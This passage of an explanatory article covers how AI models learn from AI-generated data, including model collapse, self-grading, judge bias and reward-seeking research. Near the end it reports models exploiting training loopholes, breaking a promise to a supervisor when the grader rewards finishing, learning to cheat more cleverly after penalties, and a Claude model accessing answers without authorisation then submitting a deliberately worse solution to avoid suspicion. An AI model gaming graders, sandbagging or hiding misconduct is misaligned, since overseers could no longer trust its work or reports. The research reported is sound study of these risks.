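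Wrong labels do not necessarily lock the model into wrong answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tested the method on problems outside the training set where the model's majority answer was wrong. After training, the majority answer on these problems became correct about three times as often as it would from sampling the answers again without training.

Training combines many questions into one update. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a single wrong label has little effect on that output. Errors matter when many of them push the weights in the same direction. Training on verified answers still gave higher final majority accuracy than training on majority answers, which mainly made a single attempt more likely to match the answer the model would have reached by voting.

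### How much of the work AI does

Models not only generate training data for students but also do much of the research around the training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated how much in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The company says it wants to show the public to what extent AI is building its own next version.

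According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, "led" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. One level lower, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. These two levels together made up more than 90% of the work. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

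The 26% is the company's own estimate, from a prototype index that draws on Slack messages and other internal records. It covers research and engineering in general, so it is not the share of Claude's training data or feedback that comes from Claude. But it means that models help write the code, run the experiments and prepare the data that later models learn from.

At this scale, people mostly supervise samples of the work. About 30,000 agents worked on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. People received about 50 of the most serious.

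### Which risks come with each route

Three risks recur across these methods. Models that learn from other models' output can produce less varied output, and over several generations this can lead to model collapse. A student can learn to satisfy a flawed grader or test without doing the task well. A teacher can also pass on traits that no reader would see in the data, which researchers call subliminal learning.

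| Route | Most direct risk | Further risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text for pretraining and fine-tuning | Lost variety | Hidden traits |
| Distillation from a stronger teacher | Hidden traits | Lost variety |
| AI feedback | Gamed grading | Hidden traits |
| Model-written tasks and tests | Gamed grading | Lost variety |
| Training on the model's own majority answer | Gamed grading | Lost variety |

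## Do models get worse when they are trained on model output?

A model trained on another model's text learns from only a sample of what that model could have written, so it loses some information. These losses add up when each model generates the training data for the next. Over several generations, the output becomes less accurate and less varied, which researchers call model collapse. This differs from the entropy collapse described earlier, which happens within one model's training run.

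### A bell curve copied a hundred times

The simplest example is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and carry on. The usual method of fitting, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the 100 numbers most probable. It sets the mean m to their average and the variance to:

s² = (1/100) Σ_i (x_i − m)²

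The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so s² is on average only 99/100 of the variance of the curve they came from. After t generations the expected variance is:

E[s²_t] = 0.99ᵗ

The variance is 0.90 after 10 generations and 0.37 after 100. The original curve produces a number above 3 or below −3 about once in 370 draws. A curve with a variance of 0.37, still centred on 0, does so about once in 1.4 million draws.

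Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but the curve still collapses. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with a fixed sample size the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even when every fit uses the corrected formula. This happens because each fit multiplies the variance by a slightly different random factor, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99% of the original variance. The average stays at 1 only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. In a typical run, about 36% of the variance remains after 100 generations with the corrected formula, and about 13% without it.

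The mean drifts too. The average of 100 numbers usually differs from the true mean by about 0.1, and later generations are fitted without the original data, so nothing corrects the error. After 100 generations of maximum likelihood fitting, the curve's centre is typically about 0.8 from where it started.

Larger samples slow this down. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the same loss takes 10,000 generations. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe the refitting as a random walk whose steps shrink as the sample grows. They prove that, under mild conditions, the sample has to keep growing from one generation to the next to prevent collapse.

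### Rare cases and low temperatures

When the data consist of separate outcomes, an outcome can be lost permanently. The teacher in the earlier example used the rarer of two mathematical methods in only 2% of its answers, so a set of 20 answers often left it out. A student trained only on such a set cannot teach the method to its own student. If each generation exactly copies the proportions in its sample, only one method eventually remains. The chance that it is the rarer one is 2%, the same as that method's original share.

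Sampling at a low temperature removes rare cases even when the sample is unlimited. The table shows the share of answers that use the rarer of the two methods, assuming that a single token decides between them and that every student learns its teacher's proportions perfectly.

| Generation | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.9 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.3% | 0.38% |
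| 2 | 2% | 0.81% | 0.036% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.48% | 0.001% |

For a bell curve, sampling at temperature τ multiplies the variance by τ. At a temperature of 0.9, the expected variance after ten generations is 0.32, compared with 0.90 at a temperature of 1.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, looked for the same effect in a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 questions and trained on each of its own answers twice. A common setting called top-p excluded the least likely tokens, so the model always picked a token if its probability was at least 95%. This happened for 73% of tokens in the first round and 90% after the last.

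The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% in four rounds. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but on the fifth of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. When the researchers removed the cut-off and trained on each answer only once, entropy stayed flat in the single run they did. This matches theory, because a model trained on exact samples of its own output should not change on average. Most of the drop in entropy came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from the cut-off.

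### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) credits their 2023 preprint with introducing the term, and *Nature* published the study in July 2024. They started with OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, and trained it on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each 64-token passage and wrote the next 64 tokens. The next model was trained on these continuations and wrote the training data for the one after it. They ran each experiment five times.

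They tested every generation on real Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models, trained only on generated text, did worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

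Given a passage about the builders of medieval churches, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Over the generations, a growing share of the text was text to which the first model assigned high probability, but some of it was text that the first model would never have produced. The models therefore lost variety and picked up errors at the same time. A penalty for repetition did not help, and it doubled the perplexity compared with the original model.

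The experimental design probably made the damage worse. The models wrote their text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it acts much like sampling at a very low temperature. They also trained on the same text five or ten times, and Sumit and colleagues found that a single repeat narrows a model's output. The main result for models trained without real data also assumes that each generation's text replaces all earlier text.

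### Adding to human data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues questioned that last assumption, because older web text still exists when a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each new model started from random weights. In one version of the experiment, it trained only on stories generated by the previous model, and in the other, on the original stories plus those generated by every earlier model.

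When new data replaced old data, error on the original kind of story rose with each generation, and it rose faster when the models wrote at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When the data accumulated, error stayed level or fell. The "real" stories in this experiment were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For a model that generated pictures of faces, error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

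Simple linear models show why accumulating data helps. Each generation adds a random error to the fitted weights. If the data accumulate, generation i's new data make up only 1/i of the total, so the error they add has 1/i² of the usual variance. The total variance, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the usual amount, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that amount. The table gives the total variance for three arrangements, relative to that of a first model trained on real data.

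| Number of models trained | New data replace old | All data generated, but more each time | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The middle arrangement shows that accumulation helps partly because it keeps the original data, not only because it gives later models more data.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved a similar result for maximum likelihood. Under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. They also showed that when some of these assumptions are broken, models can collapse arbitrarily fast even if the original data stay in the training set.

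### What a small generated share costs

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They studied a linear model that trains on a mixture of real and generated examples, where the generated ones follow a slightly wrong rule. In a simple case, the error on real data is approximately:

E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of quantities to learn, n is the total number of examples, p is the generated share and c² measures how wrong the generated examples are. More data shrink the first term but not the second. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, the error is:

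| Examples | No generated data | 1% generated | 10% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

This is the basis of the often-repeated claim that a model can collapse when 1% of its training data is generated. At 10,000 examples, a 1% share makes almost no difference. At 100 million, it makes the error about 100 times larger than it would be without generated data, although the model is still no worse than it was with less data. Giving the generated examples less weight does not solve the problem, because with enough data the best weight is close to zero.

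The result depends on c² staying above zero, so it does not apply to generated data that are as good as real data. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2-type language models on mixtures of original and generated stories. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the gains from more data. They expect the gains to stop eventually but did not observe this for the mixtures.

This is consistent with the work on accumulation. In the accumulation example, the hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first, but its error is 1.63 times the first model's. If all that data had been real, its error would have been one hundredth of the first model's. The generated data did limited harm, but they did not reduce the error as new real data would have.

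### What counts as collapse

Whether a model trained on model output has collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers mean any increase in error compared with training on real data, while others mean error that grows without limit. Other definitions concern the loss of variety or of rare cases, the appearance of invented content, or smaller gains from more data.

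Researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided, since the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues then asked which results apply to the largest language models, whose developers keep their old data, add new data and improve their filters. They expect no catastrophic rise in error under those conditions. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, which could especially affect minority groups, but they say it is unclear how many or how fast. (Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer among them, also worked on the accumulation study.)

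They also point out that collapse can be extremely slow. If each model copies the proportions in its sample, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, that would take trillions of generations. But a rare fact, such as one that appears on three web pages, can vanish in a single generation.

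### One real data point

In May 2026, *Physical Review Letters* published a result that news reports presented as a possible cure for model collapse. An earlier preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes bell curves and coin tosses. It proves that if a model's summary statistics are bounded, repeatedly fitting it to its own output by maximum likelihood always ends in collapse.

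For example, a model of a coin has one parameter, the probability of heads. Each new generation is trained on M tosses from the previous one, and its parameter is set to the share of heads. The share is as likely to drift up as down, but once it reaches 0 or 1, every later toss gives the same side. On average, the variance of a toss is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation. For M = 100 this factor is 0.99, the same as for the bell curve.

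If every generation also includes one toss of a real coin, the model cannot stay stuck, because the missing side eventually turns up. Jangjoo and colleagues derive how the model's parameters θ are distributed in the long run:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−2m · D(q, θ))

Here m is the number of real data points per generation, and D measures the gap between the real distribution q and the model. The number of generated data points does not appear, so one real point per generation is enough, even with far more generated points.

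A model that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate. For a fair coin and m = 1, the formula implies that the model's long-run probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 20% chance that it is below 10% or above 90%. With ten real tosses per generation, the model's estimate is typically within about 0.11 of the right value. The model does worse on rare outcomes. If the real coin shows heads once in 100 tosses and the model has stopped producing heads, a single real toss per generation brings heads back only about once in 100 generations.

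Jangjoo and colleagues write that whether one data point prevents collapse depends on the model and on the outside data. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) is less careful and announced that one data point prevents it "in all cases". A prior belief about the parameters can also prevent collapse in some models but not others. According to King's College London, the published version reports a similar result in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and the team has not yet tested the idea on larger networks.

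### Ignoring what the model already knows

Another remedy changes the training loss. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *ForTIFAI*, which later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. They noticed that a model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to unfamiliar text. In ordinary training, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Their version, truncated cross-entropy, sets the loss to zero if p is above a threshold such as 0.9, so the model learns only from tokens it was less sure of.

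In the bell curve example, suppose biased sampling multiplies the variance by 0.9 each generation. Leaving out the 10% of samples closest to the mean raises the variance of the rest by about 11%, which cancels the loss. Leaving out too many makes the variance grow without limit, so the threshold has to be chosen carefully.

The researchers tested the method over six stages with small models from the Llama and Gemma families. At every stage they added new human text and had the latest model rewrite all the earlier text, so the share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%. Models with the new loss could train on more than 2.3 times as much generated data before their performance fell below a set level. This delays collapse but does not prevent it. The models also trained for ten passes at each stage, so some of the damage may have come from repetition.

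Sumit and colleagues tried the same loss in another experiment. The loss kept the model's confidence close to its accuracy, but the model became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The entropy of its answers still fell by about 50% over four rounds, compared with 60% under ordinary training.

### Machine-made text on the web

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so they can train models on AI-generated text unintentionally. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. AI had probably written or substantially edited 10% of them, and more than a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

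The second figure is less certain. According to the Pew Research Center, which ran the study, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so about one percentage point of the current figure may be false alarms. In early 2026 it flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

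Some developers, including those of Soofi and Trinity Large, deliberately train on a larger share of generated text than this. Much of it is human-written pages that a model has reworded, so the facts and topics still come from people even if the wording does not.

There seems to be no documented case of a deployed model that got worse because it trained on earlier models' output. Gulf News' *As AI learns from AI, experts warn of model collapse* reports that the effects are "already showing up", but its examples are AI search tools that return wrong financial figures and a study of systems that look up documents while answering. Neither shows that training on generated text caused the errors. The lack of documented examples is only limited evidence that the practice is safe, because developers can discard a poor model before release, and average test scores may not reveal the loss of rare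 cases.

### What curation can do

Developers can keep text from before 2022, add new human text and filter what they collect. Shumailov and colleagues' 10% experiment and the work on accumulation both support keeping human data in the training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes an upper limit on the safe share of generated data that varies by task, and reports that a small amount of real data in each round reduces drift in image models. More human data does not improve every aspect of a model. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of their model's answers with reference answers, the model became far less confident than its accuracy justified.

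Filtering generated data by quality can also help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, reduced collapse in image generators by removing the less realistic generated images. But the choice of filter matters. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues kept only the half of a model's answers that it was most confident about, and the model became more overconfident. This kind of filter removes unusual answers along with mistakes, and adds no information the model did not already have.

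## What goes wrong when a model grades the answers it learns from?

A model that filters its own text learns nothing new, and neither does a model that grades its own answers. The clearest case is test-time reinforcement learning, described earlier, which treats a model's most common answer to a question as correct.

### Rewarding agreement

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 40%. In a large group of attempts, the right answer is usually the most common, so repeatedly training the model toward the majority answer raises its accuracy on a single attempt from 60% to nearly 100% without an answer key. If the wrong answer starts at 60%, the same training lowers accuracy from 40% to nearly zero.

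A benchmark average can rise even when a model loses the ability to answer some of the questions. If a model starts with a 60% chance of being right on each of 70 questions and a 40% chance on each of another 30, its average accuracy is 54%. If it answers the first 70 correctly and the other 30 wrongly after training, its average rises to 70%, but it no longer produces right answers to those 30 questions. A program that could recognise a right answer would nearly always have found one among 16 attempts at any of the 30 before training, but would find none afterwards.

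### Three regimes on a single problem

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how much exploration it takes to prevent this. They describe training on one problem with n possible answers. The model gives answer i with probability p_i, which it computes from a score z_i by the softmax formula. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another attempt agrees with it, which is also p_i. Training then changes each score at the rate:

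z_i′ = p_i(p_i − S) + c(1/n − p_i), with S = Σ_j p_j²

S is the average reward, so the first term raises the score of any answer that agrees with other attempts more often than average. The second term adds exploration by pulling every answer towards an equal share of 1/n, and c sets how strong this pull is.

Suppose a model gives ten possible answers a probability of 10% each, and chance raises one of them to 11%. The reward pushes that probability further up with a force of about 0.1 × 0.01, and exploration pushes it back down with a force of c × 0.01, where c sets the strength of exploration. Exploration is the stronger force only if c is greater than 0.1, or 1/n for n equally likely answers. If c is lower, a model that starts with equal probabilities soon comes to favour one answer.

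Once an answer is well ahead, more exploration is needed to bring it back. If the leading answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when:

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

M(1 − M) is at most 1/4, so none of ten answers can stay in the lead once c exceeds 10/36, or about 0.28. The table shows the leading answer's final probability according to this formula.

| Strength of exploration | Leader starts at 20% | Leader starts at 40% |
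|---|---|---|
| c = 0.05 | 95% | 95% |
| c = 0.2 | 10% | 76% |
| c = 0.3 | 10% | 10% |

Hwang and Hwang describe three regimes, depending on the value of c. When c is below 0.1, only collapsed policies, which give one answer nearly all the time, are stable. When c is above 0.28, only policies that spread over many answers are stable. Between the two values, the outcome depends on the starting policy. At c = 0.2, a leading answer that starts below about 24% falls back to 10%, and one that starts higher takes over. Preventing collapse therefore takes the least exploration early in training, before any answer has pulled ahead.

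Very strong exploration also makes the model less accurate. In the bottom row of the table, the model gives each of the ten answers equally often, so it does no better than guessing, even on a question it used to get right most of the time.

The boundaries also depend on the reward. For groups of 16 attempts and ten answers, they are about 0.09 and 0.24 when each attempt's reward is the share of the other attempts that agree with it, but 0.36 and 0.77 when only the most common answer earns a reward. A value of c tuned for one of these rewards may not work for the other.

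Hwang and Hwang tested the upper boundary on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. They started from a collapsed model and slowly raised c. In all four runs, the collapse ended at the predicted value of 0.24 or within one measurement of it. All the questions shared the same weights, and most of them settled on the same letter, an effect that the one-problem theory leaves out.

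### Temperature and even-handed exploration

Raising the temperature keeps the answers varied for longer in this model, but the policy still collapses. At a temperature of 2, the gap between two scores must grow twice as large as at a temperature of 1 to produce the same probabilities. The leading answer still earns the highest reward for agreement, so the gap keeps growing.

With a verifiable reward, a higher temperature may produce a rare correct answer, which the check then rewards. But an agreement reward gives a rare answer little credit because it is rare, even if it is correct.

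Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer from disappearing, but it can't make it overtake a more common wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 50% and the right one 30%. The reward and the exploration term depend only on how common each answer is, so training distinguishes the two only by their probabilities. Hwang and Hwang prove that the order of the probabilities then never changes, though the gap between them can shrink. To correct a wrong majority, the developer needs a signal that treats right and wrong answers differently, such as a verifier.

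The proof covers one problem at a time. When many problems share the same weights, training on one can change the answers to another, and the leading letter did change for some questions in the letter experiment. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* similarly found that a wrong majority answer sometimes became correct after training. Such corrections come from what the model learns on other questions, so a developer can't count on them for any particular question.

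### What the bonus gained and lost

Hwang and Hwang also tested full written solutions. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and 128 problems from the standard MATH-500 test, and chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. The model made eight attempts at each problem and earned a reward of 1 for each attempt that ended in the most common answer.

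To prevent collapse, the researchers added a bonus for rare answers, equal to c × −log(N/8), where N is the number of attempts in a group of eight that gave the same answer. Near collapse, a typical group has seven attempts with the leading answer and one with another. The leading answer gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, but the other answer's bonus is larger by c × log 7, or about 1.95c. The rarer answer therefore gets the higher total when c is above 1/1.95, or about 0.51.

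Whether the bonus works depends on whether it is added before or after GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts within a group, divides the rewards by their standard deviation. For seven ones and a zero, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division widens the gap between the two rewards from 1 to about 3. A bonus added afterward must overcome this larger gap, so near collapse c has to exceed 1.55. With no bonus, the model settled on one answer for 66–79% of the problems that it had not already settled at the start. With c = 0.6, it did so for 62–77% when the bonus was added after the division, but for no more than 2% when it was added before.

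The table compares accuracy on the 128 problems without the bonus and with a bonus of 0.6 before the division.

| | Agreement reward only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt (pass@1) | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one correct in 32 attempts (pass@32) | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Correct when a scoring model picks one of 32 | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The untrained model got 35.4% on a single attempt. The gain to 48.1% is roughly what one would expect if the model simply repeated its original majority answer, which was right on half the problems by design. Adding the bonus erased almost all of this gain but kept many more right answers among the attempts, which helps only if something can pick them out. When a separate scoring model chose from 32 attempts, the untrained model reached 60.3%, better than either trained version.

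The problems were unusually unfavourable to voting, and the experiment covers one small model and 200 training steps. Agreement training would look better on an ordinary set of problems, where the most common answer is usually right. A developer who will use the model's first answer may accept some loss of variety in the answers, while one with a reliable checker should prefer to keep it.

### A model that sets its own marks

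The agreement reward depends on several attempts, but in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a model with 2 billion parameters gave each of its own answers a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Most of the 2,400 prompts were moral dilemmas or questions about the model itself. The rating step was rewarded only for giving a valid number, so training did not directly push the ratings up.

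Zhong trained the model 60 times from the same starting weights. Runs that used the same version of the rating question differed only in their random draws, yet they ended up behaving very differently. Some of the trained models claimed to have feelings, which the original had always denied, and others wrote strings of hyphenated words. One learned to praise its own work, calling an answer "a full Band 10/10". GRPO uses only the differences between ratings within a group, so even a small accidental preference for one kind of answer can grow with every update, and nothing outside the model corrects it.

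The model also graded itself generously before training. When asked to grade its own answers, it gave a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were a 9. Zhong describes the work as a toy project. Some of the model's more startling claims, such as that it is conscious, may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes to every question.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether models exploit loopholes in their training without being told to. The models trained on four tasks with built-in loopholes, one of which let the model grade its own work. They often learned to use the loopholes to collect reward.

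### Outside judges and their biases

Using a different model as the judge removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the judge has its own biases. Pan and colleagues cite work from 2024 on self-preference bias, a tendency to favour text like the judge's own, and position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in a comparison. They also note that a reward model's score can change considerably when the wording changes slightly but the content stays the same.

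Position bias is easier to fix than self-preference. The developer can ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and average the results. Averaging does not remove self-preference, because the judge favours the same answer both times. If a judge adds 0.1 to the score of every answer written in its own style, a student gains 0.1 by adopting that style. Training then reinforces an answer in the judge's style over a better answer in another style whenever the difference in quality is less than 0.1.

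Training also makes a judge's mistakes matter more. A reward model learns from a fixed collection of answers, but the student's answers change with every update. According to Pan and colleagues, the reward model must therefore score answers that are less and less like the ones it learned from.

Exploration can make this worse, because varied attempts also find flaws in the judge's grading. Suppose a student can't solve a problem, but one attempt in 1,000 contains a confident phrase that the judge mistakes for a proof. When that attempt appears in a group where all the others score zero, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as a rare correct solution, because the update depends on the judge's scores and not on whether the answer is actually correct.

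Where a mechanical check exists, it closes this gap. For other subjects, developers can use several judges. If three judges each accept a given bad answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three accept it only 0.1% of the time. But judges from the same model family probably share many of the same errors, so three may catch few more bad answers than one. Judges from different developers are a better choice, although they may have trained on the same web pages or on one another's output.

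People can also check a sample of the grades. If 1% of 160,000 graded answers contain a trick, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% contain it, the chance is about 10%. A trick is rare when the student first finds it and becomes common only after training reinforces it, so repeated small samples during training are more useful than a single large one at the start.

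Flawed feedback can come from users as well as judges. If a model playing a user gives higher ratings to financial plans that omit the risks, the student learns to omit them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, list biased user feedback during self-training among the causes of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples becomes dishonest more widely. They found that contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated areas, and that reducing the share of bad examples improved honesty only slightly. Those percentages are for bad examples in the data, so they don't show how much biased feedback would have the same effect.

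### Learning what the grader wants

A student model may exploit a weak grader without having any internal representation of it. A more capable model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend.

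| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | A model considers what will score well and rigs the software tests | A model considers rigging the tests, expects the grader to notice and solves the task properly |
| **No reward-seeking** | A program trained on a boat game goes round in circles to collect points | A model solves the task without considering the score |

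The two models in the right-hand column may produce identical work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart by changing what a model has learned about its grader. They train two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learns that its grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy learns the reverse. Both copies then face the same choice, and the difference in their behaviour measures how much they follow the grader.

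The researchers do not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model would probably disbelieve some of the invented preferences. It might also recognise the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

They applied this method to copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve its abilities. In one test, the model had made a promise to a supervisor and could finish a programming task only by breaking it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

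| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late copy | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The documents about an honest grader lowered that rate, so the late copy's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about its grader.

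Copies of the model from later in training might simply absorb documents more readily, so Højmark and colleagues also looked at programming style, such as the choice of quotation marks. Over 14 sets of programming tasks, later copies sided more often with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied between sets. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the model's preference between them changed little during training.

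Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points. The o3 copies had no safety training, so their figures do not describe a finished product.

It is unclear whether other models respond the same way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a single course project and does not overturn the o3 result, but the effect may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model undergoes and on which tasks.

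An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 suggests that a model's habit of cheating can also stay confined to graded work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. It cheated on many graded tasks but behaved as well as the ordinary model elsewhere, and refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused.

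### Could varied training make this worse?

More varied training has mostly looked beneficial so far, but *Physics of RL*, an analysis with a toy model, hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Most arguments about how such traits spread have been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test these arguments.

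Reward-seeking can spread because training reinforces everything that tends to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Its central term is the covariance between a trait and the reward:

Cov(x, R) = mean(xR) − mean(x) × mean(R)

Here x is 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the others. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 4 of 16 attempts, and 3 of those 4 succeed, compared with 3 of the other 12. The covariance is 3/16 − 4/16 × 6/16, or about 0.09, which is positive, so thinking about the grader becomes more common even though the reward depends only on success. In a simulation with a small table of actions, *Trait Hitchhiking* showed that traits became more or less common depending on whether they occurred with good actions. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts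 could not spread.

A rough calculation shows how training on more kinds of task can favor a general strategy over methods that work on only one. Suppose that in each kind of task, a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts by a method that works only there, and in 0.1% by reasoning about what the grader wants, which works everywhere. With one kind of task, the local method gets 100 times as much reinforcement. With 100 kinds of task and the same total training, each local method gets a hundredth of what it got before, while reasoning about the grader gets as much as before because it is reinforced in every task. Reasoning about the grader then gets as much reinforcement as each local method, and with more kinds of task it gets more. If it starts ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many kinds of task to match them.

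The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows the same kind of trade-off. Greater variety made up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes was nearly straight on a log-log plot. By the same argument, varied training should also favour many useful abilities that work across tasks, such as careful arithmetic, which helps in physics, accounting and programming. A developer who narrows the training to avoid reward-seeking may therefore lose some of the general skill that the training was meant to produce.

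Developers might try to influence what a model tries during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reward can only act on the motivations that come up during exploration. If a model solves its tasks for the intended reasons from the beginning, and never considers the grader, the reward reinforces those reasons. This argument is theoretical, and it becomes harder to apply as models learn more about how developers train them.

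Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that such motives will arise. It points to inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it does not teach the model to disobey instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can have unwanted effects.

The usual remedies for a biased judge work much less well against reward-seeking. Adding tasks on which the grader and the developer disagree does not help if the model predicts the grader correctly, because it still earns full marks. Penalties can also backfire. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation of a case in which its Claude Mythos model gained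 unauthorised access to the right answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

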